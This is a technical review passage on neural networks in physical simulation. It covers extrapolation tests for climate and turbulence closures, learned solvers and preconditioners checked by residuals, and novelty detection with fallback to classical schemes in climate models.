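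### Separating poor extrapolation from a harder problem

A larger error in a warmer climate does not prove that a network extrapolates badly, because heavier storms may be harder for any model to predict. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, correct for this with a ratio:

relative error = error of the network in the new conditions / error of a network trained on those conditions.

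Suppose a network trained on winter data has an error of 3 in winter and 6 in summer, while a network trained on summer data has an error of 4 in summer. The winter network's relative error in summer is 6/4, or 1.5. The rest of the increase from 3 to 6 arises because summer is harder.

Germain and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. A network trained on warm-climate data was only slightly less accurate in that climate than the original network was in the present one. Most of the increase in the original network's error in the warm climate therefore comes from extrapolation, not from the difficulty of that climate.

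Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use differences between seasons as a substitute for climate change, because existing data contain them. They trained 336 networks of seven kinds, each on a single season in one of four regions, and tested each offline on the other three seasons, for 1,008 tests in all. For every kind of network, the relative error grew with the statistical distance between the inputs of the training and test seasons. There were exceptions, and for some outputs a network trained on another season beat the one trained on the test season.

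To check whether seasons are a fair substitute, they trained up to 200 simple networks to predict monthly rainfall. Networks that performed better under a change of season also tended to do better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The correlation was statistically significant in three of the four regions. This supports using seasons to rank networks, but the warming over those 40 years was much smaller than 4 degrees, and all of these tests were offline.

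In a further test on radiation at the ground, a classical formula with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy when applied to a different season, but it was the least accurate in its training season. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then trained separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the inputs relevant to it. This version was more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula in the training season. Developers can use this approach only if they know the physical regimes in advance, as they do for clear and cloudy skies.

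### Turbulence closures around an unfamiliar body

Zhang and colleagues tested closures on new geometries using six bodies in a steady stream: a circle, an ellipse, a square, a diamond and two triangles. They trained each closure on five shapes, ran it on the sixth, and repeated this for every shape. For comparison, they trained closures on the test shape itself. The table shows average errors for two of their four closures, one that returns the turbulent force and one that returns the Reynolds stress. SST is a standard classical closure.

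| Quantity | Force closure: same shape | Force closure: new shape | Stress closure: same shape | Stress closure: new shape | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity along the stream | 3.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 21.5% |
| Pressure | 22.1% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 25.7% | 62.1% |
| Turbulent energy | 30.2% | 44.6% | 23.0% | 29.5% | 72.5% |
| Drag | 12.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 11.7% | 15.5% |

Predictions of every field were less accurate on a new shape, and the stress closure's velocity error nearly tripled. Both closures were still clearly better than SST on these fields. The ellipse was the hardest shape for the stress closures, probably because it is the most streamlined. On the ellipse, one closure not in the table had a 97 percent error in one stress component.

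The drag results are less convincing than they look. The force closure's average drag error fell from 12.4 to 7.0 percent on new shapes even though its pressure error rose. Zhang and colleagues explain that drag is calculated by adding up the pressure over the whole surface, so errors in different places can cancel. The drag errors also varied widely between shapes. For the square, the force closure's drag was 19 percent too low, while SST's was 15 percent too high, but SST was closer to the reference for three of the six shapes.

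All six flows had a Reynolds number of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues expect the closures to work at other values because the average flow past a cylinder changes little between about 5,000 and 200,000. They have not tested this for the other shapes.

### Rescaling an input

Relative humidity works as an input because its range is similar in both climates. In fluid flow, developers can get a similar effect with dimensionless inputs. Agdestein and Sanderse (2026), in *Approaching the optimal closure*, use them in closures for large-eddy simulation. If A is the matrix of velocity gradients at a point and |A| its size, their closures compute the stress as

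stress = Δ²|A|² × N(A/|A|, Re_Δ), with Re_Δ = Δ² × (average size of A)/ν.

Here Δ is the width over which the simulation averages the flow, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and N is the network. The first input describes the pattern of the gradients without their size. The second, the filter-scale Reynolds number, is the ratio of inertia to friction at the smallest resolved scale.

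Suppose the training flows are air, with ν = 0.000015 m²/s, Δ = 0.01 m and average gradients between 50 and 100 per second. An engineer then wants to simulate water, with ν = 0.000001 m²/s, Δ = 0.002 m and an average gradient of 150 per second. The new gradient is 50 percent above the largest in the training data, and the viscosity is 15 times smaller. The rescaled input, however, is

- training: 0.01² × 50/0.000015 = 333 up to 0.01² × 100/0.000015 = 667
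- new flow: 0.002² × 150/0.000001 = 600.

The new case falls inside the training range. If N returns 0.05 at a point where the gradient is 150, the code multiplies that output by 0.002² × 150² = 0.09 and gets a stress of 0.0045 m²/s² (per unit of density). With Δ = 0.004 m and the same gradient, Re_Δ would be 2,400, which is outside the training range whatever units are used.

Agdestein and Sanderse trained three kinds of network on steadily forced turbulence in a periodic box, at three viscosities. At a higher Reynolds number than any in training, one design's stress error rose only from about 44 to 49 percent. The dissipation, the rate at which the closure removes energy from the resolved flow, was more sensitive. Without Re_Δ as an input, the networks removed too much energy at low Re_Δ and too little at high Re_Δ. Adding Re_Δ as an input mostly kept them closer to the correct rate, although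 one design removed about 1.5 times too much at the highest value.

They then ran the same networks on a Taylor–Green vortex, a regular pattern of swirls that breaks up into turbulence and dies away. The table gives the median dissipation as a multiple of the correct value. The last row covers only two of the three designs.

| Flow | Without Re_Δ | With Re_Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Forced turbulence | 1.34–1.38 | 1.27–1.28 |
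| Taylor–Green vortex, same Δ | 1.99–2.07 | 1.74–1.80 |
| Taylor–Green vortex, Δ twice as wide | 1.37–1.38 | 1.59–1.61 |

When the vortex was most turbulent, its Re_Δ values were within the range of the forced flows used for training, but the dissipation was still far too high. The vortex has less energy in its unresolved eddies than forced turbulence with the same Re_Δ, and Re_Δ alone cannot capture that difference. With the wider Δ, adding Re_Δ as an input made the results worse. Even where it improved the dissipation, it made the velocity field slightly less accurate.

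Squeezing an input into a fixed range is a weaker remedy than making it dimensionless. Zhang and colleagues scale each velocity gradient by the stream speed and body width, then pass the scaled gradient g to the network as g/(|g| + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A gradient of 10 becomes 0.91 and a gradient of 100 becomes 0.99, so two very different flows can give the network nearly identical inputs.

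### Built-in symmetry

A symmetry guarantees one kind of extrapolation. If a closure treats all directions alike, what it learned from a jet pointing right also applies to the same jet pointing up, even if the training data contained no upward jets. On a grid of cubic cells, a solver can have this property exactly only for the 48 rotations and reflections that map a cube onto itself.

Two of Agdestein and Sanderse's three designs have this symmetry built in. With enough parameters, all three had stress errors of 44 to 45 percent on turbulence like that in the training data, though the symmetric designs needed 25 times fewer parameters to reach that accuracy. Agdestein and Sanderse estimated that any closure using only the pattern of gradients at one point would have an error of at least 43.9 percent. All three networks were close to this limit, and because the training flow had no preferred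 direction, the unconstrained network could learn the symmetry almost completely from the data.

Enforcing symmetry did not give a clear advantage at new Reynolds numbers or on the decaying vortex either. It helps a model generalize only between flows that are rotated or reflected copies of each other, and a more turbulent flow is not such a copy of a calmer one. Agdestein and Sanderse caution that full rotational symmetry may be too restrictive near walls, where turbulence has preferred directions. They did not test walls or a new grid resolution.

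### Training data from the extreme end

If the developer knows which way conditions will change, training on data from the far end of that change can let the model interpolate instead of extrapolate. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, showed this for climate with random forests instead of neural networks. A convection scheme trained only on the present climate failed to reproduce climate change. It succeeded when trained on both climates or on the warm one alone, because regions outside the tropics in the warm climate resemble the tropics of the present one.

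Germain and colleagues found the same with neural networks. Their networks were more accurate when trained on the warm climate and tested on the present one than the other way around.

Training on extreme data works only if those data also contain the milder conditions. A warm planet still has cool regions, but a box of constantly stirred turbulence has neither a calm start nor a slow decay. The Taylor–Green vortex was less turbulent than any of Agdestein and Sanderse's training flows, yet their closures removed about twice as much energy from it as they should have.

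Training data for more extreme conditions can also be hard to produce. Nobody can observe a climate 4 degrees warmer, so the data must come from another model, and the network learns that model's errors too. In turbulence simulations, higher Reynolds numbers need finer grids, and the extra computation limited how high Agdestein and Sanderse could go in their tests. For new geometries, it is unclear which shape would count as the most extreme, since no single shape produces all the flow patterns of the others.

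## Using a network only inside an iteration that checks its own result

A network that extrapolates badly need not spoil the result if classical code checks its output against the equations and corrects it until they hold. This can be done for large linear systems, such as the one for the pressure in incompressible flow. The network supplies a starting guess, a direction for the next correction or a preconditioner, and a classical iteration runs until the residual is below a set tolerance. If the network is wrong, the iteration takes longer or never reaches the tolerance, and the program can detect both.

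### Why the answer does not depend on the network

Write the system as Ax = b, with exact solution x\* and current guess x. The residual is r = b − Ax. Since b = Ax\*, this equals A(x\* − x), so the error is x\* − x = A⁻¹r and

‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖r‖,

where ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which A⁻¹ can stretch a vector. The network does not appear in this bound. It holds whether x came from a good network, a bad one or a random number generator, and computing r takes only one multiplication by A.

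However, the tolerance limits the residual, not the error. Suppose the two equations are x₁ = 1 and 0.001 x₂ = 0.001, so that both unknowns equal 1. The guess (1, 0) leaves a residual of only 0.001, but its second value is 0 instead of 1. Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is 1,000, so the bound on the error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the actual error.

The relative error is at most the condition number, ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖, times the relative residual. For steady heat flow in a rod with fixed end temperatures, the condition number is about 4,000 on a grid of 100 intervals and 400,000 on a grid of 1,000. A relative residual of 10⁻⁶ therefore guarantees an error below about 0.4 percent on the first grid and 40 percent on the second. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible b. Still, an engineer who refines the grid may also need to tighten the tolerance.

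Conservation of mass is easier to guarantee. In the pressure solve, the residual in a cell is, up to scaling, the net outflow left after the pressure corrects the velocities. The tolerance therefore limits this outflow whatever the condition number, even if the pressure itself is less accurate.

The program must calculate the residual from A and b, and should not stop just because the guess has stopped changing. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (Meng, Zhao and Heinlein, 2026) describes learned iterations whose updates became small while the residual was still large.

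### Learned starting guesses

The simplest design calls the network once, before the classical iteration starts. The iteration converges under the same conditions as before, and at the same rate. If the network's guess has an error 100 times smaller than the usual guess, the solver skips the work of reducing the error by a factor of 100. That is half the work if the solver has to reduce the error by a factor of 10⁴, but only a sixth if the factor is 10¹². Meng and colleagues report the same pattern from experiments, and note that no general theorem guarantees any saving. In a time-dependent run, the network's guess also has to be better than the solution from the previous step, which requires no extra computation and is often close.

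Meng and colleagues describe a solver by Illarramendi and colleagues for the pressure in incompressible flow. A network takes the net outflow of every cell and the positions of obstacles and returns a pressure field, which Jacobi sweeps refine until it meets the tolerance. A Jacobi sweep recomputes each value from its neighbours, so it quickly removes errors that vary from cell to cell but hardly affects those that extend across the domain. On a uniform rod with 30 intervals, a standard damped version shrinks the tenth-longest wave in the error by a third per sweep, but the longest by only 0.4 percent. If the network gets the large-scale pressure wrong, the sweeps will still reach the tolerance, but very slowly.

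Multigrid, a much stronger classical method, repeats such sweeps on successively coarser grids, where a long wave in the error spans fewer cells and shrinks faster.

### A learned update that keeps the true solution fixed

A network can also take part in every iteration. In an early design, Hsieh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, started from a classical sweep Ψ and added a correction:

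Φ(u) = Ψ(u) + GHw, with w = Ψ(u) − u.

Here w is the change that the classical sweep makes, H is a network without activation functions or constant terms, and G sets the correction to zero wherever the boundary condition fixes the value. At the true solution u\*, the classical sweep changes nothing, so w = 0. H is linear and returns zero when w = 0, so Φ(u\*) = u\* for any weights.

This does not ensure that the iteration reaches u\*. Take a single unknown, and suppose that each classical sweep multiplies the error by 0.9. The sweep then changes u by a tenth of the error, and if H multiplies that change by a number h, the new factor is 0.9 − 0.1h:

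| h | Error factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | The classical method |
| 5 | 0.4 | Faster |
| 9 | 0 | Exact after one step |
| 20 | −1.1 | Diverges |
| −1 | 1 | Never moves |

With h = −1 the correction cancels the sweep, so every u is a fixed point. A program that stops when the updates vanish would then accept the starting guess, whereas a residual check would reject it. Hsieh and colleagues write that failed generalisation carries no risk of a wrong result because the iteration would not converge, which is too optimistic for a program that only checks the updates.

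On a real grid the error contains many waves. The iteration converges from every starting guess only if the spectral radius of its matrix is below 1, which means that every wave shrinks in the long run. The value h = 9 suits a wave with a classical factor of 0.9, but it changes a factor of 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8. H therefore has to treat long and short waves differently. The matrix depends on the shape of the domain and on the grid, but not on the heat sources or the boundary values. If the iteration converges for one set of sources, it therefore converges for all of them on the same shape and grid, but there is no such proof for new shapes and grids.

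Hsieh and colleagues trained their solver on a 64 by 64 square grid and tested it on 256 by 256 grids, including an L-shaped domain and one with cylinders cut out. The iteration converged in every test and needed 18 to 49 percent of the arithmetic of a comparable multigrid method. *Implicit Neural Solver for Time-dependent Linear PDEs with Convergence Guarantee* (2019) extends the fixed-point argument to time-dependent linear equations.

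### Alternating a network with classical sweeps

*A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs* (Zhang, Kahana and colleagues, 2022) introduces a solver that uses a nonlinear network trained to solve the whole equation approximately. Most iterations are Jacobi sweeps. Every so often, the program instead gives the network the current residual and adds the network's output to the guess.

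The network and the Jacobi iteration correct different errors. In a one-dimensional test with 30 intervals, the network reduced the seven longest waves in the error but not the shorter ones, which it sometimes made worse. After 400 iterations, Jacobi alone still had an error of about 10⁻², and Jacobi with a learned starting guess had an error of about 10⁻⁴. HINTS, which called the network once every 25 iterations, reduced the error to rounding level after about 200 iterations.

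Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal Hybrid Neural Solvers for Parametric PDE Systems*, prove a convergence condition for methods of this type. Suppose the sweeps multiply short-wave errors by at most ρ and do not enlarge long-wave errors. Suppose also that the network multiplies long-wave errors by at most δ and short-wave errors by at most C. One round then multiplies the total error by at most

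√2 × max(δ, Cρ).

If ρ is 0.1 and δ is small, a network that enlarges short waves fivefold still gives a factor of 0.71. If it enlarges them eightfold, the bound rises to 1.13 and no longer guarantees convergence. More sweeps per round make ρ smaller, which explains why too few can cause divergence. But Liu and colleagues assume the limits δ and C instead of building them into the network, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained model will converge.

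HINTS can also stagnate. A nonlinear network may return a small correction even when the residual is zero, which would move the iterate away from the exact solution in every round. Zhang and colleagues rescale the network's input so that the iteration can converge to rounding error. According to Meng and colleagues, nonlinear learned corrections can still stall or even increase the residual after reducing it quickly at first.

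The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency, is a harder case because Jacobi sweeps can enlarge its long-wave errors. HINTS converged in Zhang and colleagues' tests because the network removed these errors faster than the sweeps enlarged them. Convergence therefore depends on the network, and outside its training regime the run may produce no answer, though the residual check would still prevent the program from accepting a wrong one.

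### A step length that cannot increase the error

When A is symmetric and positive definite, as the pressure matrix usually is, the program can prevent a bad correction from doing harm. HyDEA, a pressure solver by Bai and Bian (2025), in *Hybrid deep learning and iterative methods for accelerated solutions*, treats the network's output d only as a direction, and classical code calculates how far to move:

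new x = x + αd, with α = rᵀd / dᵀAd.

This α minimises the squared error eᵀAe along d, where e = x\* − x. The step reduces eᵀAe by (rᵀd)²/(dᵀAd), which is never negative, so no direction can increase the error. If the residual is (2, 1) and the network returns (1, −2), then rᵀd = 0 and the guess does not change.

HyDEA therefore alternates these steps with the conjugate gradient method, a classical algorithm for such matrices. If conjugate gradient restarts from the current residual r each time, its first step moves along r and reduces the error by at least a fixed fraction. The combination then converges for any network output, apart from rounding error.

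Bai and Bian trained the network on artificial linear systems for a 128 by 128 grid. With the same weights, HyDEA solved a flow on a 512 by 512 grid at ten times the Reynolds number. They report that HyDEA converged faster than conjugate gradients alone, including versions with a multigrid preconditioner, for flows with fixed and moving obstacles. A network that predicted the pressure without iteration failed in complex flows.

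The new Reynolds number and the obstacles are a milder test than they seem, because neither changes the pressure matrix. The Reynolds number enters the system only through b, and the code represents obstacles as forces on the fluid. The network still has to handle new residuals, but the matrix is the one it was trained on. The finer grid does change the matrix, and in that test the code interpolates between the two grids.

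### Preconditioners that change between steps

The conjugate gradient method is a Krylov method, so it builds the solution from combinations of r, Ar, A²r and so on. Each iteration multiplies its standard error bound by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. With κ = 10,000, the bound falls to a millionth of the initial error after about 725 iterations. If a preconditioner reduces κ to 100, about 72 are enough.

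The conjugate gradient method requires a preconditioner that is linear, symmetric, positive definite and the same at every step. A network can meet these requirements by design. In several methods that Meng and colleagues review, the network takes the matrix A as input once and outputs a triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries, and the code uses M = LLᵀ as the preconditioner. For any non-zero vector v, vᵀMv = ‖Lᵀv‖² is positive whatever the network's weights are. Because this is a hard constraint, a badly trained L only increases the number of iterations, as long as rounding errors stay small.

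A network that reads the residual and returns a correction is usually nonlinear, so it acts as a different preconditioner at each step. This can make the residual estimate wrong in GMRES, a Krylov method for general matrices. Standard right-preconditioned GMRES applies the preconditioner to several vectors separately and finds the best combination of the results. It then applies the preconditioner to the same combination of the original vectors to get the solution. A nonlinear preconditioner gives a different result when applied after combining, so the estimated residual no longer matches the solution returned. Flexible GMRES avoids this by storing every preconditioned vector and combining those directly, which takes more memory. Its residual cannot rise within a cycle, but it can stagnate if the network's vectors don't help reduce it.

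### Iteration counts and total time

Liu and colleagues compared their solvers with algebraic multigrid, which builds its coarse levels from the matrix, on the equations for elastic solids. The learned method is a single-level version in two dimensions and a four-level version in three. These are the average numbers of iterations to a relative residual of 10⁻⁶, with the best of three multigrid variants in each row:

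| Problem | Use | Learned method | Multigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | On its own | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| Two dimensions | Preconditioner | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Three dimensions | On its own | 7.9 | 21.1 |
| Three dimensions | Preconditioner | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Three dimensions, stiffness varies with direction | On its own | 8.5 | 238.4 |
| Three dimensions, stiffness varies with direction | Preconditioner | 6.9 | 30.1 |

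The fair comparison is with multigrid as a preconditioner, because engineers normally use it that way on hard problems. Multigrid then needs fewer iterations than the learned method in two dimensions and more in three. But each learned iteration takes a lot of computation. In three dimensions, the published algorithm does 50 Jacobi sweeps at the start of each iteration and 50 more after each of four network corrections, so 7.4 iterations take roughly 1,850 sweeps. The three-dimensional systems were also small, with only 11,055 unknowns. The table is good evidence that the learned corrections remove errors that multigrid handles badly, but not that they save time.

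A Krylov method can make the single-level version converge much faster. On the first three-dimensional problem, the single-level version had not converged after 500 iterations on its own, but it converged in 25 as a preconditioner in flexible GMRES.

Another of their tests, on heat flow, comes close to extrapolation. Heat spreads a million times more easily in one direction than in the other. The single-level solver needed 9 iterations when the easy direction was horizontal and 175 when it was vertical, although the two problems are nearly the same on a square. Liu and colleagues drew the ratio of the two conductivities uniformly between 10⁻⁶ and 1, so only about one of their 12,000 training samples would have had a ratio below 10⁻⁴. The network had been trained on almost nothing like the test problem, and this raised the number of iterations nearly twentyfold. The final residual met the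 same tolerance in both cases.

*On the Geometry Transferability of the Hybrid Iterative Numerical Solver* (2022) reports that HINTS also solved flow through porous material and an elasticity problem on shapes that were not in its training data. Retraining the network for the new shape made HINTS converge faster.

Speedups depend heavily on the classical method used for comparison. Huang and colleagues cite an audit by McGreivy and Hakim, who found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid-related equations. Zhang and colleagues report that HINTS was up to about 100 times faster than the corresponding classical methods, but this was on one-dimensional problems, which ordinary elimination solves directly with one forward and one backward pass.

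The time a network saves must also exceed the time spent training it. Huang and colleagues measured how many solves this takes when a network replaces the whole solver and is compared with multigrid. With 1,000 training samples, it took about 30,000 solves on a 64 by 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. A network used only for starting guesses would probably need at least as many, because the classical iteration still has to run. The pressure solve is a favourable case, since a long simulation may solve tens of thousands of systems with the same matrix.

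### Nonlinear equations and wrong closures

The error bound assumes a linear system with exactly one solution. A nonlinear system can have several, and a learned starting guess can change which one the iteration finds. In the earlier closure example, where the shear could be 1, 2 or 3, Newton's method (the standard iteration for such equations) finds 1 from a starting guess of 1.2 and 3 from a guess of 2.8. The residual is zero in both cases, so checking it cannot show which solution is physically right.

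The iteration also cannot repair a wrong closure, because the closure's output is already part of A or b when the iteration begins. Suppose a rod has a uniform heat source and both ends at 0°, and a learned closure makes the conductivity 20 percent too low. The exact solution of the resulting system is 25 percent too hot everywhere. Tightening the solver's tolerance, even to a residual of 10⁻¹², only brings its answer closer to these wrong temperatures. Catching the error requires a check on the closure itself, or a bound on the error relative to the original equations instead of the discrete system.

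## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during a run and falling back

A hybrid solver can check a learned component, such as a closure, at every time step. It computes a score from the network's input or output and compares it with a threshold. If the score is acceptable, the solver uses the network's output; otherwise it weakens the output or switches to a classical method, called the fallback.

*Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020) describes an early version of this fallback, which Vladimir Krasnopolsky and colleagues introduced in 2008 as the compound parameterization. One network imitates a scheme in a climate model, and a second network predicts the first one's error from the same inputs. When the predicted error exceeds a threshold, the climate model runs the original scheme and stores the case for retraining. In a test on solar radiation, the check rejected fewer than 1 percent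 of the outputs and greatly reduced the most extreme errors.

Fallbacks use up some of the time that the network saves. If a network is 60 times faster than the original scheme and the fallback handles a fraction f of the calls, the calls together take at least 1/60 + f of the original time. The speedup drops to about 37 times when f is 1 percent and 9 times when f is 10 percent. *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (2021) reports a 60-fold speedup in a Korean weather model even with fallbacks, but only because the model also called the radiation scheme less often.

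### How the scores are computed

**Distance from the training data.** The simplest check asks whether each input lies between its smallest and largest training values. In the earlier example of air columns, scale temperature and humidity so that the warm, humid training data lie at (1, 1) and the cold, dry data at (−1, −1). The warm, dry column at (1, −1) then passes this check. A one-class support vector machine instead computes

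s(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the xᵢ are selected training inputs, the αᵢ are positive weights and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With γ = 1 and both weights equal to ½, the score is 0.50 at either training point but 0.02 for the warm, dry column. A cutoff of 0.1 would reject it.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** The developer trains N networks from different random starting weights and computes the variance of their outputs,

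σ² = Σ (fᵢ(x) − mean)² / (N − 1).

The networks tend to agree where the training data tightly constrain their outputs and to differ elsewhere. But they can also agree on a wrong value. If five networks return 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, their standard deviation σ is only 0.07, even if the true value is 4.

**Predictive variance.** A Gaussian process gives the variance

k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where k lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and K holds the similarities among the training inputs. With one training point and similarities between 0 and 1, this is 1 − s², which is zero at the training point and approaches 1 far away. A network can instead have an extra output that it learns to match to its own error. This takes little extra computation, but the error estimate can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model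 Using Machine Learning* (2025), on a network that predicts what a satellite would measure, reports that its error estimates were less reliable for the larger, rarer errors. Those are the errors a check most needs to catch.

**Physical checks on the result.** The program can test whether the energy budget closes, whether the density is positive, or whether a quantity that should never grow has grown, as in McGreivy and Hakim's correction. It can also test whether the values stay within their earlier range. *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs* (2026) points out that many classical fluxes guarantee this, but a learned flux may not. These checks need no training data. A clear failure proves something is wrong, but passing proves much less, as Gueyffier's results at Mach 4 showed.

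### Which scores rise where the error rises

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared five methods on a closure whose exact answer is known. An algebraic formula gives three coefficients of the turbulent stress from two inputs, which measure how strongly the flow stretches and rotates the fluid. The formula changes form with the sign of a quantity D. Grogan and colleagues trained each method on the whole input space, then only on inputs with D ≥ 0, and then only on inputs with D ≤ 0. These are the root-mean-square errors over the whole space, in units of 10⁻³:

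| Method | Trained everywhere | Trained on D ≥ 0 | Trained on D ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 0.46 | 37.5 | 41.4 |
| Dropout: one network with random parts switched off | 0.85 | 42.6 | 58.9 |
| Variational inference: weights drawn from a fitted distribution | 0.88 | 28.1 | 82.3 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.02 | 17.7 | 27.6 |
| Approximate Gaussian process, 1,000 points | 1.68 | 20.5 | 59.0 |

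With training on D ≥ 0, every method's uncertainty rose outside the training region, broadly in line with the error, but the ensemble and the variational network gave uncertainties much smaller than their errors there. With training on D ≤ 0, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. Only the disagreement among the ensemble's members followed this pattern, while the other scores increased with distance. The ensemble was still overconfident just outside the training region, which is a serious weakness because a run that drifts away from familiar conditions passes through there first.

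The exact Gaussian process was the most accurate method, but its training time grows with the cube of the number of points, n, and its memory with n². For the 80,000 training points in the full data set, the covariance matrix K has 6.4 billion entries and needs 51 gigabytes in double precision. The ensemble needs far less memory, although a solver would have to evaluate 40 small networks in every cell at every step. Grogan and colleagues consider the ensemble the most practical choice overall. They suggest returning to a classical closure when the uncertainty is high, but they have not yet tried this inside a flow solver.

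### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that none of these uncertainties has, by building an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability 1 − α, called the coverage. The developer sets aside n calibration cases that the network was not trained on and computes the error in each. With the errors sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold τ is the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The interval is the prediction plus or minus τ.

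With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest error. The new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering all 100 would not change their joint probability. Its error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most τ with a probability of at least 90 percent. This holds for any network, although an inaccurate one gives a wide interval.

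The guarantee holds only on average over cases like those in the calibration set. If a tenth of the columns contain storms, intervals that miss every storm can still reach 90 percent coverage by covering every calm column. The coverage also depends on which calibration cases the developer draws. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that this coverage follows a Beta distribution under mild assumptions, which gives a typical deviation of 3 percentage points in this example.

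A run that leaves the training regime also leaves the calibration set behind. According to *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025), the coverage is then only guaranteed to be at least

1 − α − d,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.3, the 90 percent guarantee falls to 60 percent.

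Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, show how quickly d can grow. For the heat equation with a standard kind of random starting profile, they prove that d = 1 between any two times, however close. Heat flow damps the finest ripples fastest, and a continuous profile contains infinitely many ripples from which to tell the two times apart. On a grid the distance is smaller. If all p grid points drift upwards by an amount m between calibration and use, and each has independent random variation of size 1, then

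d = 2Φ(m√(2p)/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drift of only 0.1, d is 0.06 with one point, 0.52 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. The guaranteed coverage falls from 90 percent to about 84 percent, 38 percent and nothing. Correlations between neighbouring points usually make the effect weaker in real data.

Coverage can be much better than these bounds, particularly if the equation damps errors. But in Stiller and colleagues' tests on unstable linear equations, small changes in the coefficients pushed the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals below the 90 percent target at later steps. A weighted version, which gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new one, met the target throughout. Its guarantee requires a linear equation and a known family of starting distributions, so it does not cover fluid flow. The weighted version also returned infinitely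 wide intervals when the new cases differed too much from the calibration cases. Such an interval gives no information about the answer, but a solver could use it as a signal to fall back.

### Novelty detection in a corrected climate model

Climate modellers have tested detection and fallback in full simulations. A group at the Allen Institute for AI used a network trained on a simulation with 3-kilometre cells to correct a global atmosphere model with cells about 200 kilometres wide. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) reports that when the network corrected the winds as well as temperature and humidity, temperature errors grew quickly within seven days and eventually made the run unstable.

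Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, added a detector, so that each column follows

dx/dt = f(x) + η(x) g(x),

where f is the classical model, g the learned correction and η the detector's output, which is 1 for familiar columns and 0 for novel ones. They set the support vector machine's cutoff at the lowest score in the training data. These are the results of year-long runs, compared with the fine simulation:

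| Run | Columns without correction | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model only | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction without winds | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction with winds, no detector | 0% | Crashed after 38 days | Crashed after 38 days |
| With winds, smallest and largest values | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| With winds, support vector machine on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
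| With winds, support vector machine on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The support vector machines prevented the crash and made the model more accurate than either the classical model or the correction without winds. They switched off the correction in about half of all columns, even though the cutoff would have rejected none of the training columns. Sanford and colleagues varied the cutoff and got the best results when the detector rejected 40 to 60 percent of columns. No independent list shows which columns were novel, so the researchers could judge the detector only by the quality of the run. The fine simulation used for comparison also supplied the training data, so the test does not show how the detector would work in another climate.

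The range check also prevented the crash, but the run's temperature error was more than twice that of the classical model. Sanford and colleagues attribute this to late detection. The learned correction had overheated the upper air near the equator before the check began to reject those columns. The classical model then took over from this overheated state, and the excess heat persisted because nearly every equatorial column remained outside the training range. The support vector machine in the table rejected columns early enough to prevent the warming, but a smoother version, with a smaller γ, also reacted too late.

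### Fading the correction out

An on/off switch can produce a sharp jump between neighbouring columns, because the correction is often largest just before the detector rejects it. Sanford and colleagues therefore also tried a ramp. If z is the score minus the cutoff, the ramp multiplies the correction by

η = (z + ζ)/(2ζ) for z between −ζ and ζ,

with η = 1 above this range and 0 below it. This smoothed the jumps and lowered the temperature error from 1.58 to between 1.45 and 1.53 K, depending on ζ. Rainfall improved slightly, while the amount of water vapour became slightly less accurate. The choice between a switch and a ramp therefore made little difference to the yearly averages.

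Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, blend a learned convection scheme with a classical one in the climate model ICON. Their network predicts its own error, and the code ranks this prediction against the validation data as a percentile q. The learned scheme then gets the weight

λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀),

limited to values between 0 and 1, and the classical scheme gets 1 − λ. In the main version p₀ is 10 and p₁ is 60, so a predicted error at the 35th percentile gives equal weight to both.

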